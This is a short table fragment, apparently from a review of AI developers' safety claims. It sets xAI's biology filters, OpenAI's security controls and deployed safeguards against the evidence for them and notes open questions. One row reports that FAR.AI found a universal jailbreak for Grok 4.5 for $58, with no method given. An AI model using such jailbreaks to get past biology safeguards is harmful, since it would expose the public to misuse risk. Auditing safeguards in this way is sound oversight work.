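| xAI's filters stop almost all direct requests for restricted biology | None on direct requests; FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58 | The filters' miss rate |
| Security controls make OpenAI's unguarded models hard to steal | None | Whether the controls work |
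| The safeguards that testers saw are the ones in use | CAISI's security test of the released ChatGPT agent, which did not cover biology | Whether the biological classifiers run unchanged on every platform |
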